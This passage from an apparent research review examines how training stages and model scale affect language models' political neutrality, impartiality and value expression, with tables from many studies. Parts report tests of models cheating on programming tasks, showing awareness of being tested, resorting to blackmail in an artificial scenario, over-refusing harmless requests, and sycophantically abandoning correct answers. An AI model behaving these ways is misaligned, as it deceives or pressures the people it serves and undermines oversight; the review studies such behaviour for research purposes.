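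The two datasets also differ in size and in what users request. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples and Alpaca about 47,000. This difference in size is unlikely to explain the result. The WildChat model came close to its peak neutrality after 9% of its training, or about 69,000 examples counting repeats, while the Alpaca model trained on about 140,000 in total and barely became more neutral. The different requests are harder to rule out, because the comparison changes both the requests and the answers.

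### Preference pairs that differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. The paired answers mostly differed in length, tone or style rather than stance, and the team describes the drift as minimal.

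In their UltraFeedback results for abortion, immigration and climate change, all three methods lowered the probability of a neutral answer on every topic, by between 0.05 and 0.24. These drops are smaller than the 0.38 rise on immigration from SFT, but their consistency suggests that ordinary preference data may slowly reduce the neutrality that a model learned from chat logs.

The team then created pairs that did differ in values. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open chat model, wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the experiment, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how the stance probabilities changed in the Llama 3 3B model that had already been trained on WildChat.

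| Topic and method | Change in support when support is preferred | Change in neutral when support is preferred | Change in opposition when opposition is preferred | Change in neutral when opposition is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | +0.46 | −0.40 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
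| Abortion, DPO | +0.84 | −0.86 | +0.90 | −0.85 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.43 | −0.40 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

DPO removed most of the model's neutrality on abortion in both versions. PPO changed almost nothing, which the team attributes to the penalty for diverging from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the drift grew.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards, but moves the model only part of the way towards an unfamiliar one. The immigration results fit this explanation, but the abortion results don't, because DPO raised opposition by slightly more than it raised support. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, was also 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from that setting rather than from the method.

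In both versions the preferred answer took a side, so the experiment shows only that preference training can remove neutrality. Testing whether it can also create neutrality would require pairs that rank a balanced answer above a one-sided one.

### From an uneven mixture to a leaning

Most training data contain a mixture of opinions. Liu and colleagues varied that mixture using survey questions, of which 200 divided people by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They set some questions aside for testing and reworded each of the others 25 times. From these they built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

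Every model started with SFT. Some stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, with DPO and then GRPO, or with GRPO and then DPO. Liu and colleagues scored each resulting model by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer and n₂ is the same number for the second group. Answers that matched neither group don't count. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer to 126 of 200 questions, the Republican answer to 54 and some other answer to 20. Its agreement with Democrats is 126/180, or 0.70. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.10.

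A score of 0.5 means that a model agrees equally with both groups, but it can get that score without ever giving a balanced reply. For example, it could always give the Democratic answer on guns and the Republican answer on taxes.

All five training paths exaggerated the training mixture's imbalance when the models directly answered questions whose rewordings were in the training data. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, on questions the team had set aside, and this leaning levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Reasoning first reduced the exaggeration, so the models' agreement roughly matched the training mixture, but it did not remove the leaning.

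Liu and colleagues also tested whether more training could remove a model's political leaning. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each version further on different mixtures of answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture, with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, brought every version to equal agreement with both parties. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the versions stayed close to where they had started. A strongly partisan version returned to 0.5 only when a clear majority of the answers opposed its leaning. When training included GRPO, some versions couldn't reach equal agreement on any of the mixtures.

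DPO can change a model's leaning when the data consistently oppose it. This probably explains the large shifts on abortion, where Bhatia and colleagues' pairs all pushed in one direction. In a balanced mixture, half the pairs push each way and largely cancel out, so there is little net pressure to change the leaning.

Two models can thus have the same final training stage, with the same balanced data, and still differ in even-handedness because of their earlier training. To match the training recipes of a small and a large chat model, researchers therefore also have to match the mixture of opinions in the first SFT dataset.

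### Fine-tuning alone in Gemini

The experiments on values described so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team ran a related test on two much more capable models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team applied SFT to each base model using Gemini's own data, with no RL or other post-training, then compared the resulting models with the finished versions that Google offers to users.

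The tests covered awareness of being tested, cheating on a programming task, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and dilemmas in which a model could act against its developers' wishes. The team also looked for unwanted behaviour in replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Across these tests, models that had only SFT after pretraining behaved very much like the finished models. This surprised the team, which concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together.

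They caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. None of the tests measured political neutrality or how the models weigh people's lives, though refusals of harmless requests are closely related to the refusals in WildChat. The experiment can't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of SFT because it varied neither.

### Why deleting examples often fails

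In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reports that when SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that display the trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. The team also investigates why.

Researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model several times on the same 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of OLMo 3, an open model, changing only the author of the answers. They then measured how often each resulting model doubted that the year was 2026 and how often it resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario.

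Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the team used OLMo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team also tried Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers (the models that write the training answers), and the student's behaviour again tended to follow the teacher's. These comparisons are better evidence for inheritance than the one between WildChat and Alpaca, because the prompts didn't change.

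For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. When the team replaced only Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's, the student model's answers no longer expressed doubt about the date. When the team instead deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the doubts remained almost unchanged. The results for blackmail were similar, using 540 role-play prompts.

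The team considers several explanations. The filter may miss mild examples of the trait. The model may also infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it is meant to be, and act as that assistant would where it has no examples. Replacing an answer, unlike deleting it, gives the model an example of what to do instead.

The team also measured how much distress the model expressed when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. The distress, by contrast, depended on the prompts in the training data and hardly at all on the teacher. Nobody has run the same experiment on neutrality, so we don't know which pattern neutral answers follow.

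The follow-up also complicates the finding that SFT alone nearly reproduces the finished Gemini models. Google DeepMind's team notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher model has acquired it, for example through RL. RL may therefore still matter if it shaped an earlier model that wrote some of the SFT answers.

### Inherited neutrality and claims of emergence

Here, a behaviour is emergent if it appears as models grow without anyone having trained them to show it. To claim that impartiality is emergent, a researcher has to rule out that the models copied it from their training examples. Models can learn neutrality from a general instruction dataset such as WildChat even if the developer had no neutrality policy.

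Searching the training data for political questions may not be enough either, because distillation can pass on a political leaning even when the data contains no such questions. Liu and colleagues found this with every student model and dataset they tried, even when the students trained only on a teacher's answers to 5,000 school mathematics questions. The teachers in their experiment took political sides, so it is not yet known whether distillation also passes on a tendency to stay neutral.

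Even if a model stays neutral after researchers delete every neutral political answer from its SFT data and retrain it, it may still have copied its neutrality from the teacher. Gemini's doubts about the date also survived deletion, even though they came largely from the teacher's answers. A better test would keep the prompts but replace the answers with ones from a teacher that takes sides. If the model still gave neutral answers, pretraining would be a much more plausible source, and tests of the base model could help confirm it.

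Copying a teacher's answers could even make larger models sound more impartial than smaller ones. If a developer fine-tunes a small and a large model on the same neutral teacher's answers, the large one may imitate the teacher more closely. More pretraining would then have a real effect under that recipe, but the effect would be better imitation, so the larger model would sound more partisan if the teacher were partisan.

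## Comparing a base model with its chat version

When a chat model gives impartial answers, comparing it with its base version can help show where the impartiality came from. Post-training probably produced any impartiality that appears only in the chat model, but it can't have produced what the base model already shows. However, a chat model answers a question while a base model continues the text, so a careless comparison may measure only that difference.

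### Putting the same question to both models

The comparison needs a chat model and the exact base checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) that the developer trained it from. Developers of open-weight models often publish both, but outside researchers cannot test the base versions of closed models such as Claude.

If both models wrote freely, the base model might wander off into a forum post. The experimenter therefore reads the answer from the next-token probabilities. The prompt describes the choice, lists options A and B, and stops exactly where the answer should come, for instance after "Answer:". Then

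share for A = P(A) / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters as the next token.

If P(A) is 0.54 and P(B) is 0.36, A's share of the two is 60%. The share is also 60% if the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, but it means very little then, because the model gave 95% of its probability to something other than an answer. The experimenter therefore has to set a minimum for P(A) + P(B). Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, required an average of 80%, while Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, accepted anything above 30%. This total depends heavily on how the prompt ends. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts partway through a line of structured data, so that only the decision was missing. With looser endings, the probability that base models gave to valid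 answers fell from about 90% to under 10%.

This check can exclude neutral models from studies of impartiality. A chat model that would answer "Both groups matter equally" gives little probability to either letter, so the filter removes it. The excluded pairs may be the ones in which post-training produced the most neutrality. Adding "No preference" as a third valid answer reduces the problem, and researchers should also report which pairs they dropped and why.

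Both models need to see the options in both orders. Suppose a base model gives Japan a 90% share when Japan is listed first and 20% when it is listed second. The log-odds, ln[ p / (1 − p) ], are 2.20 and −1.39. Half their sum is the model's lean towards Japan, and half their difference is the effect of position:

lean = (2.20 − 1.39) / 2 = 0.41

position effect = (2.20 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.79

A lean of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% share for Japan. The position effect is more than four times as large, so an experimenter who used only one order would have measured mostly the effect of position. Labels can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

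Finally, each model should answer prompts written both in plain text, which suits the base model, and in the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The figures in this invented example are the average share for the country the models favour, so 50% means no lean.

| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 65% |
| Chat | 70% | 50% |

When the experimenter tests both models in the same format, the share falls by only 10 or 15 points. If the experimenter tests each model only in its usual format, the share falls from 80% to 50%, and post-training seems to have removed the whole lean. The extra 15 to 20 points come from the change of format.

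Post-training teaches a model to act as an assistant after the chat template's markers, so plain text may hide part of what the chat model learned. But the template is unfamiliar to the base model, so neither format is the correct one. Laubrock bases the main comparison on identical plain prompts and treats any comparison across formats as confounded.

### Base models that always pick the first option

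A direct comparison can fail badly. Liu and colleagues gave their survey questions, which had two to five options each, to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and recorded the option number each model gave the highest probability. All three models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues decided that these answers didn't express values and left them out of their analysis.

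A score based on such answers can still look meaningful. Suppose the first option is the Democratic majority's answer on 90 of 200 questions, the Republican majority's on 70, and neither group's on 40. A model that always picks the first option then agrees with Democrats on 90 of the 160 questions where it matches either group, a score of 0.56. If its chat version scores 0.50, the study would report that post-training removed a slight Democratic lean, even though the 0.56 came entirely from the order in which the survey lists its options.

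The check on valid answers would miss this error, because a model can pass it by giving 95% of its probability to "1". Swapping the order of the options would catch it, and might also reveal a lean that the top answers don't show. In one of Laubrock's tests, the base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of texts as AI-written with the options in one order and none with the options reversed. Position decided nearly every answer, but the log-odds can still differ between texts after averaging over both orders.

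Chan and colleagues would object even to a base model that passed all these checks. They compare it to a program trained to sort tumours into benign and malignant. If someone used this program to guess patients' gender and it did worse for older patients, they shouldn't conclude that it has a bias in recognising gender, because it wasn't trained to do that. Similarly, they argue, a base model isn't trained to reason correctly, so its reasoning errors shouldn't be treated as biases, and findings about base models may not carry over to chat models.

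The objection is strong for logic problems, which have correct answers that a base model may not be trying to give. It matters less for impartiality if the experimenter claims only to measure how post-training changes the model's probabilities. A base model's probabilities reflect what tends to follow similar questions in its training text, so the experimenter can compare them with the chat version's without assuming that the base model was trying to answer.

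### 120 pairs and 10,050 human decisions

Shapira and colleagues' study is a good template for comparing base models with their chat versions, although it measures how well models predict people, not how impartial they are. They assembled 120 pairs from 23 model families and used 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, which lasts 20 rounds, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to get a buyer to purchase it. The other games were a price negotiation and ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

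For each decision, the model received the rules and the history of the game so far. Its probabilities for answers such as "accept" and "reject" served as a forecast. Within each pair, the model whose forecasts correlated better with the real decisions won. In addition to the 80% filter, the team dropped a pair from a game if both models' correlations were below 0.3. About half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four kinds of game) passed both filters.

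| Setting | Base model predicted better | Chat model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

When each model used its usual format, base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games, or 9.7 for every loss. They won 5.0 for every loss when both models in a pair received plain text, and 5.3 when both received the chat template. The format may therefore explain part of their lead, but not most of it.

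The last two rows of the table show the opposite result, with chat models predicting people better in games that people play only once and in choices between two gambles. The bargaining game shows the same reversal between rounds. Chat models won 61 to 32 in the first round, and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes a model's forecasts towards behaviour that people approve of. In a simple game played once, people roughly follow theoretical recommendations, so this shift makes the forecasts more accurate. Over many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, so the same shift makes the forecasts less accurate. The one-shot results make it unlikely that post-training made the models worse at everything. It might still have made them worse at using a long history, and the team acknowledges that it can't rule out every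 alternative.

The 213 wins provide less independent evidence than the count suggests, because 97 of the 235 comparisons used Qwen models. The direction of the result is still convincing, because base models won more often than they lost in each of the seven largest model families.

### Predicting favouritism and endorsing it

A base model can predict retaliation accurately without valuing it. If a base model gives a 70% probability to a rescue team saving its own compatriots first, that may be a good estimate of what rescue teams do, or of what people write about them. If its chat version gives 50%, that may reflect a rule about what an assistant should recommend. The probability could then drop without any change in what the model expects people to do.

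The wording of prompts can help to separate a model's predictions about people from what it endorses. One prompt could end with "Most people would save" and another with "The right group to save is". If post-training changes only the second answer, it has changed what the model endorses or is willing to recommend. If both answers become more impartial, post-training has also changed the model's forecasts of human behaviour, perhaps making them less accurate.

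The games suggest that both may change. One of Shapira and colleagues' prompts asked the models to predict what a human would do, and base models still beat chat models 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard wording. Prompts that assigned a selfish or fair-minded character also made little difference. The chat models' errors therefore don't come only from giving their own choice when asked for someone else's. Nobody has run the same test on favouritism, for example by asking base and chat models to predict how much real donors give to their own country and to others.

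### Partiality before and after post-training

Post-training made models more partial in *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), a study from the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of three large models, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen1.5 72B. They asked about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics, with separate questions about the policies' content, benefits and harms. A program scored the sentiment of the replies using a dictionary of positive and negative words. The table shows how much more favourable the replies about Biden were than those about Trump, averaged over the three models.

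| Question | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| What are the policies? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive effects? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| What are their negative effects? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

All three differences between base and chat models were statistically significant. Their size is less certain, because a base model that drifts off the subject will produce similar scores for both candidates. Refusals could have affected the chat models' scores. A group of 18 chat models, including these three, refused 35.6% of the time when asked about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of the time when asked about Trump's. Refusing to list harms can make the replies about Biden look more favourable on average.

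Potter and colleagues also had each model vote 100 times, with the order of the candidates reversed in half of the runs. The three chat versions always chose Biden. Among the base versions, Qwen chose him 100 times, Llama 85 times and Mixtral 47 times. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was first, so they look more like a position effect than political balance. Mixtral's nearly even split could reflect either even-handedness or random choice.

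*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that post-training mostly reduced partiality between groups. It measured ingroup solidarity, which is how much more often sentences about "we" are positive than sentences about "they", and outgroup hostility, which is how much more often sentences about "they" are negative than sentences about "we". Both are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference between the groups. Instruction-tuned models had lower ratios than base models, mostly below 2. Once the analysis accounted for model family, the drop was significant for hostility but not for solidarity.

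Results varied by model. Tuning lowered both measures in J2-Jumbo and only solidarity in Dolly 2.0, while both measures rose with tuning in Google's text-bison. The J2-Jumbo result comes from a prompt that instructed the model to write the sentences, so the prompt format may explain some of the drop.

The most recent comparison also found that instruction tuning moved model families in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) had models choose between a local custom and a personal preference. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India can either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. The 318,720 variations differ in the people's countries, ages and genders and in who prefers what. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to allow the personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly more likely. It made Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B less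 likely to allow it, and the shift was largest in Mistral, whose chat version allowed the preference in fewer than 1% of cases.

Some of the shift in Mistral and DeepSeek could have occurred because the chat versions guessed less than the base models. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a base model that always picked the first one would allow the preference about half the time. A chat version that understood the question and favoured customs would allow it less often, and tuning would seem to have changed the model's priorities. This can't explain the result for Llama. Its chat version allowed the preference about a third of the time, and its base version did so even less often, well below the rate for guessing.

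Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the developers describe their models. Meta says it trained Llama for helpfulness and safety with human feedback, which might favour a user's own wishes, while Mistral presents its model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. Borah and colleagues stress that this link is only a correlation. Their test also measures a trade-off between custom and choice, not equal weighting. How much a model's answer depends on the country would be a closer measure of equal weighting. The chat models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Comparing this gap before and after post-training would test whether post-training makes treatment more equal.

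Post-training can also change an impartiality score by making a model favour a particular kind of answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chat models with people in several experiments. In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a comparison with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit.

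To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost, one had only pretraining, one was fine-tuned for general chatbot use, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. As a control, Centaur can help separate the effect of chat training from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chat. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the conclusion is about the two biases, not their other finding that the models were more altruistic than people in collective action problems.

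A bias towards "no" can make a model look more or less impartial, depending on how the question is worded. "No" is the impartial answer to "May I put my own child before a stranger?" but the partial answer to "Must I treat my child and a stranger alike?" Suppose chat training adds 20 percentage points to the rate of "no" answers and changes nothing else. Post-training would then appear to make the model more impartial on the first question and less impartial on the second. Asking both questions and averaging the impartiality scores removes most of this effect, just as swapping the order of the options does for position bias.

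Abstract and concrete questions can also give different results. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent chat models a standard questionnaire about values and then a set of dilemmas. Universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) had a lower relative priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for eight of the ten models, while benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) had a higher one for all ten. The average changes were −0.53 for universalism and +0.64 for benevolence on a six-point scale.

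None of the dilemmas set universalism against benevolence. Each of these values conflicted only with power or achievement, so a model never had to choose between strangers and friends. The results therefore do not establish that models endorse impartial concern in theory but favour their own circle in practice. Zhang and colleagues also tested no base models. Their result is still a good reason to ask base and chat models both kinds of question, because post-training could change the answers to general statements about equality without changing the choices in particular cases.

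Post-training therefore has no consistent effect on partiality. It increased the lean towards Biden in 2024 models, mostly reduced hostility towards outgroups in 2023 models, and shifted the balance between custom and choice in different directions. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on the fine-tuning data.

### What a model represents and what it reports

A chat model may answer differently from its base version because it represents the question differently, or because it turns the same representation into a different answer. Laubrock aimed to separate these two causes using judgements that have a correct answer. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their chat versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI.

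To find out what the models represented, Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input. The measure d′ describes how well a probe's output, or a model's own answer, separates human-written from AI-written text. Zero is chance, higher values mean better separation, and a negative value means that human texts are rated as more AI-written than AI texts are. The probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to zero and often below it.

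Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56) when both versions received the same plain prompt. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Probes of the chat versions could still separate the texts well, so the models had not lost the information. The effect varied a lot, however. Laubrock tried three wordings of the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three.

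Post-training improved answers on another kind of judgement. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers, while their chat versions did. A base model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the relevant information.

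To find where the change occurs, Laubrock then copied internal activity from one version of a model into the other while it processed the same prompt. For the authorship question, copying the activity at the words of the text made little difference from the middle layers onwards, but copying it at the words after the text, where the question appears, carried over the change in the answers. This is good evidence that post-training mainly changed how the models used what they had read. In one of the two models tested this way, however, the representation of the text also contributed in the earlier layers.

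*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation inside chat models. The study used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the activity that produces the answer around layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving an answer until layer 17. Disabling a small set of components that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and left accuracy nearly unchanged. The opinion signal was more spread out in the other two models.

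Chen and colleagues didn't test base models, so their experiment can't show whether post-training created these components. Ren and colleagues found that base models can also be sycophantic, so some of the mechanism may already exist after pretraining. Chen and colleagues' experiment does show how a model can retain a correct answer and still give another one because of something else in the prompt.

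A neutral answer about two nationalities could arise in the same way. The chat model might still represent whatever led its base version to favour one country, but no longer use it in the answer. Nobody has tested this directly, and Laubrock's method doesn't transfer easily, because a probe can learn authorship and truth from correct answers, and there is no set of correct answers for how much a life in Japan should count. Training a probe to recognise the nationality of the people in a prompt would show only that the model represents nationality, not that it gives any nationality more weight. Post-training can also change the representation itself, as Sun and colleagues found for race.

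Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 added examples of judging whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. When correctly labelled, these examples improved the model's answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed its answers about chat messages, because features that mark AI writing in news articles can mark human writing in chats. By analogy, a few thousand examples of judging two nationalities equal might also change a model's answers about other groups, and not always towards equality. This remains speculative until someone runs the experiment on values.

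Laubrock also told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. A perfect reasoner would shift its log-odds that a text was AI-written by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two prompts. Base models shifted by less than that, and most chat models by more. If post-training also makes models respond more strongly to the number of lives at stake, it will move their exchange rates towards one to one even if they favour one country over another as much as before.

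### What a gap at one size can show

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter base model answers impartially 30% of the time and its chat version does so 60% of the time, in the same format and with every check in place. Then post-training with this recipe raised the share of impartial answers to these questions by 30 percentage points. If the base model had already reached 60%, post-training would not have been needed to reach that share.

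The gap reflects all of post-training, so it doesn't identify which stage is responsible. It also comes from a single training run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) points out that differences in bias between models could come from pretraining, fine-tuning or random variation in training. Repeating the post-training with different random seeds would show how much of the 30-point gap is due to chance. Chatbot text in the pretraining data can make the gap smaller, because the base model may have learned some of the assistant's neutrality before post-training.

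Comparing a base model with its chat version at one size does not measure the effect of scale. The comparison gives Y(small, recipe) − Y(small, base), while the scale effect in base models is Y(large, base) − Y(small, base), which requires measuring the large base model. The invented figures below are all consistent with the same 30-point gap in the small model.

| Effect of scale on base models | Small base | Small chat | Large base | Large chat |
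|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| More impartial | 30% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Less impartial | 30% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The chat models score 60% at both sizes in every row, so testing a large chat model as well would not show which row is correct.

Even if the gap between base and chat models changes with size, that change alone is not enough to separate the effects of scale and post-training. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game, the median lead of base over chat models, measured as a difference in correlation, grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Larger base models may have predicted people better, larger chat models may have predicted them worse, or developers may have given the larger models more post-training. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to plot the base and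 chat models' correlations separately against size and find out whether the post-training recipes differed between sizes.

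## Measuring the trend with size in base models alone

One way to look for a scale effect is to leave out post-training and ask base models of several sizes the same questions. If the models were all trained on the same text in the same order, a trend in their answers can't come from differences in post-training or training text.

### Series that vary mainly in size

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released eight base models for this kind of comparison, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. They also released 154 checkpoints per model and tools for reconstructing the data a model had been trained on by any point.

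A few settings still differ between the models. The smallest model's learning rate is about eight times the largest's, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers while the smaller 410-million-parameter one has 24. The training text, which is the same for every model, probably matters more than these settings. When Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, scores on a gender bias test improved with no change in model size.

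Pythia has only one training run per size, so a single unusual run could distort the trend. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk by adding nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. Overall accuracy was similar between runs of the same size, with two clear outliers among the 50 runs. Individual answers were less stable, with agreement between runs of about 0.5 on two multiple-choice tests, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers. Gender bias scores also varied widely, which the team attributes to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Whatever the cause, a gap in such a score between one small model and one large one is weak evidence of a trend.

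Two other open series come from the Allen Institute for AI. Its OLMo models are larger and more recent, and the institute publishes their training text and checkpoints, but each generation has only a few sizes. The amount of training text also differs between sizes, with about 4 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 5 trillion for the 13-billion one. For DataDecide, the institute trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 different text collections, so researchers can check whether a trend depends on the choice of text. But larger DataDecide models were trained on proportionally more text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of more training text.

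### What to put on the horizontal axis

The difference in size between models depends on whether embeddings are counted. Going by the model names, Pythia's largest model is about 170 times the size of its smallest. Without embeddings, the ratio is about 600, because embeddings make up much of a small model. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings.

The number of training tokens is a natural measure for comparing one model's checkpoints, but developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a halfway checkpoint isn't equivalent to a finished run on half the text. Small models can also get worse with more training. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy fell somewhere between 20 and 200 billion tokens at every size below 410 million parameters. If a model's answers become more random late in training, it may seem to lose a preference between two groups when it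 has only become worse at answering.

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text. Since every finished Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, ranking them by computation gives the same order as ranking them by size. Halfway through training, however, the 2.8-billion-parameter model has used about as much computation as the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model. If the answers from these two checkpoints differ in impartiality, the division of computation between size and text matters, and a plot against computation alone would not show this.

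Comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size addresses a slightly different question, whether models that predict text better also give more impartial answers. Losses can be compared fairly within Pythia, because all its models split the same text into the same tokens, but usually not between series.

Benchmark scores are the worst choice for small base models. On four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, all their models scored about as well as random guessing, so those scores couldn't rank the models.

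Published trends can point in opposite directions depending on the axis and the measure. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that more capable models differed more from a representative human sample. Takemoto plotted models' judgements about self-driving cars against parameter count and found that larger models were closer to people. The two studies asked different questions, so the choice of axis may not be why they disagree. Both also include post-trained models, so neither trend can be attributed to pretraining alone.

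### Refusing harmful requests without being trained to

Harry Law's *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) gives a reason to expect larger base models to behave better. Human writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and promises, so a model can't predict it well without learning what people consider acceptable. Post-training then selects among tendencies the model already has. If so, alignment with human norms should deepen with scale, and some of the improvement should come from better pretraining alone.

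Law names two findings that would count against this view, though neither would test the prediction about scale: base models whose behaviour doesn't depend on how a prompt frames the situation, and post-training that works just as well on a system that has never learned from anything human.

*Are base models aligned by default?*, an online experiment that followed the essay, tests it. The experimenter wrote 28 short scenarios in which someone asks an AI for something harmful, such as a phishing email, and ended each prompt with "I would choose to". Five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave probabilities for the next token. Verbs such as "refuse" and "decline" counted as pro-social, and verbs such as "help" and "write" as anti-social. The pro-social share is the probability of the pro-social verbs divided by the combined probability of both groups.

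| Qwen3 base model | Pro-social share (95% interval) | Probability of pro-social verbs | Probability of anti-social verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.04 (0.00–0.09) | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| 4B | 0.55 (0.40–0.70) | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 8B | 0.67 (0.57–0.77) | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| 14B | 0.76 (0.67–0.85) | 11.5% | 3.5% |

The share doubled from 1.7B to 14B. The pro-social verbs became more likely and the anti-social ones less likely, so the rise isn't just an effect of dividing one small number by another. When the experimenter removed the scenario and left only "I would choose to", the probabilities of both groups of verbs fell almost to zero, so the rise isn't just because larger models give the word "refuse" a higher probability in any context.

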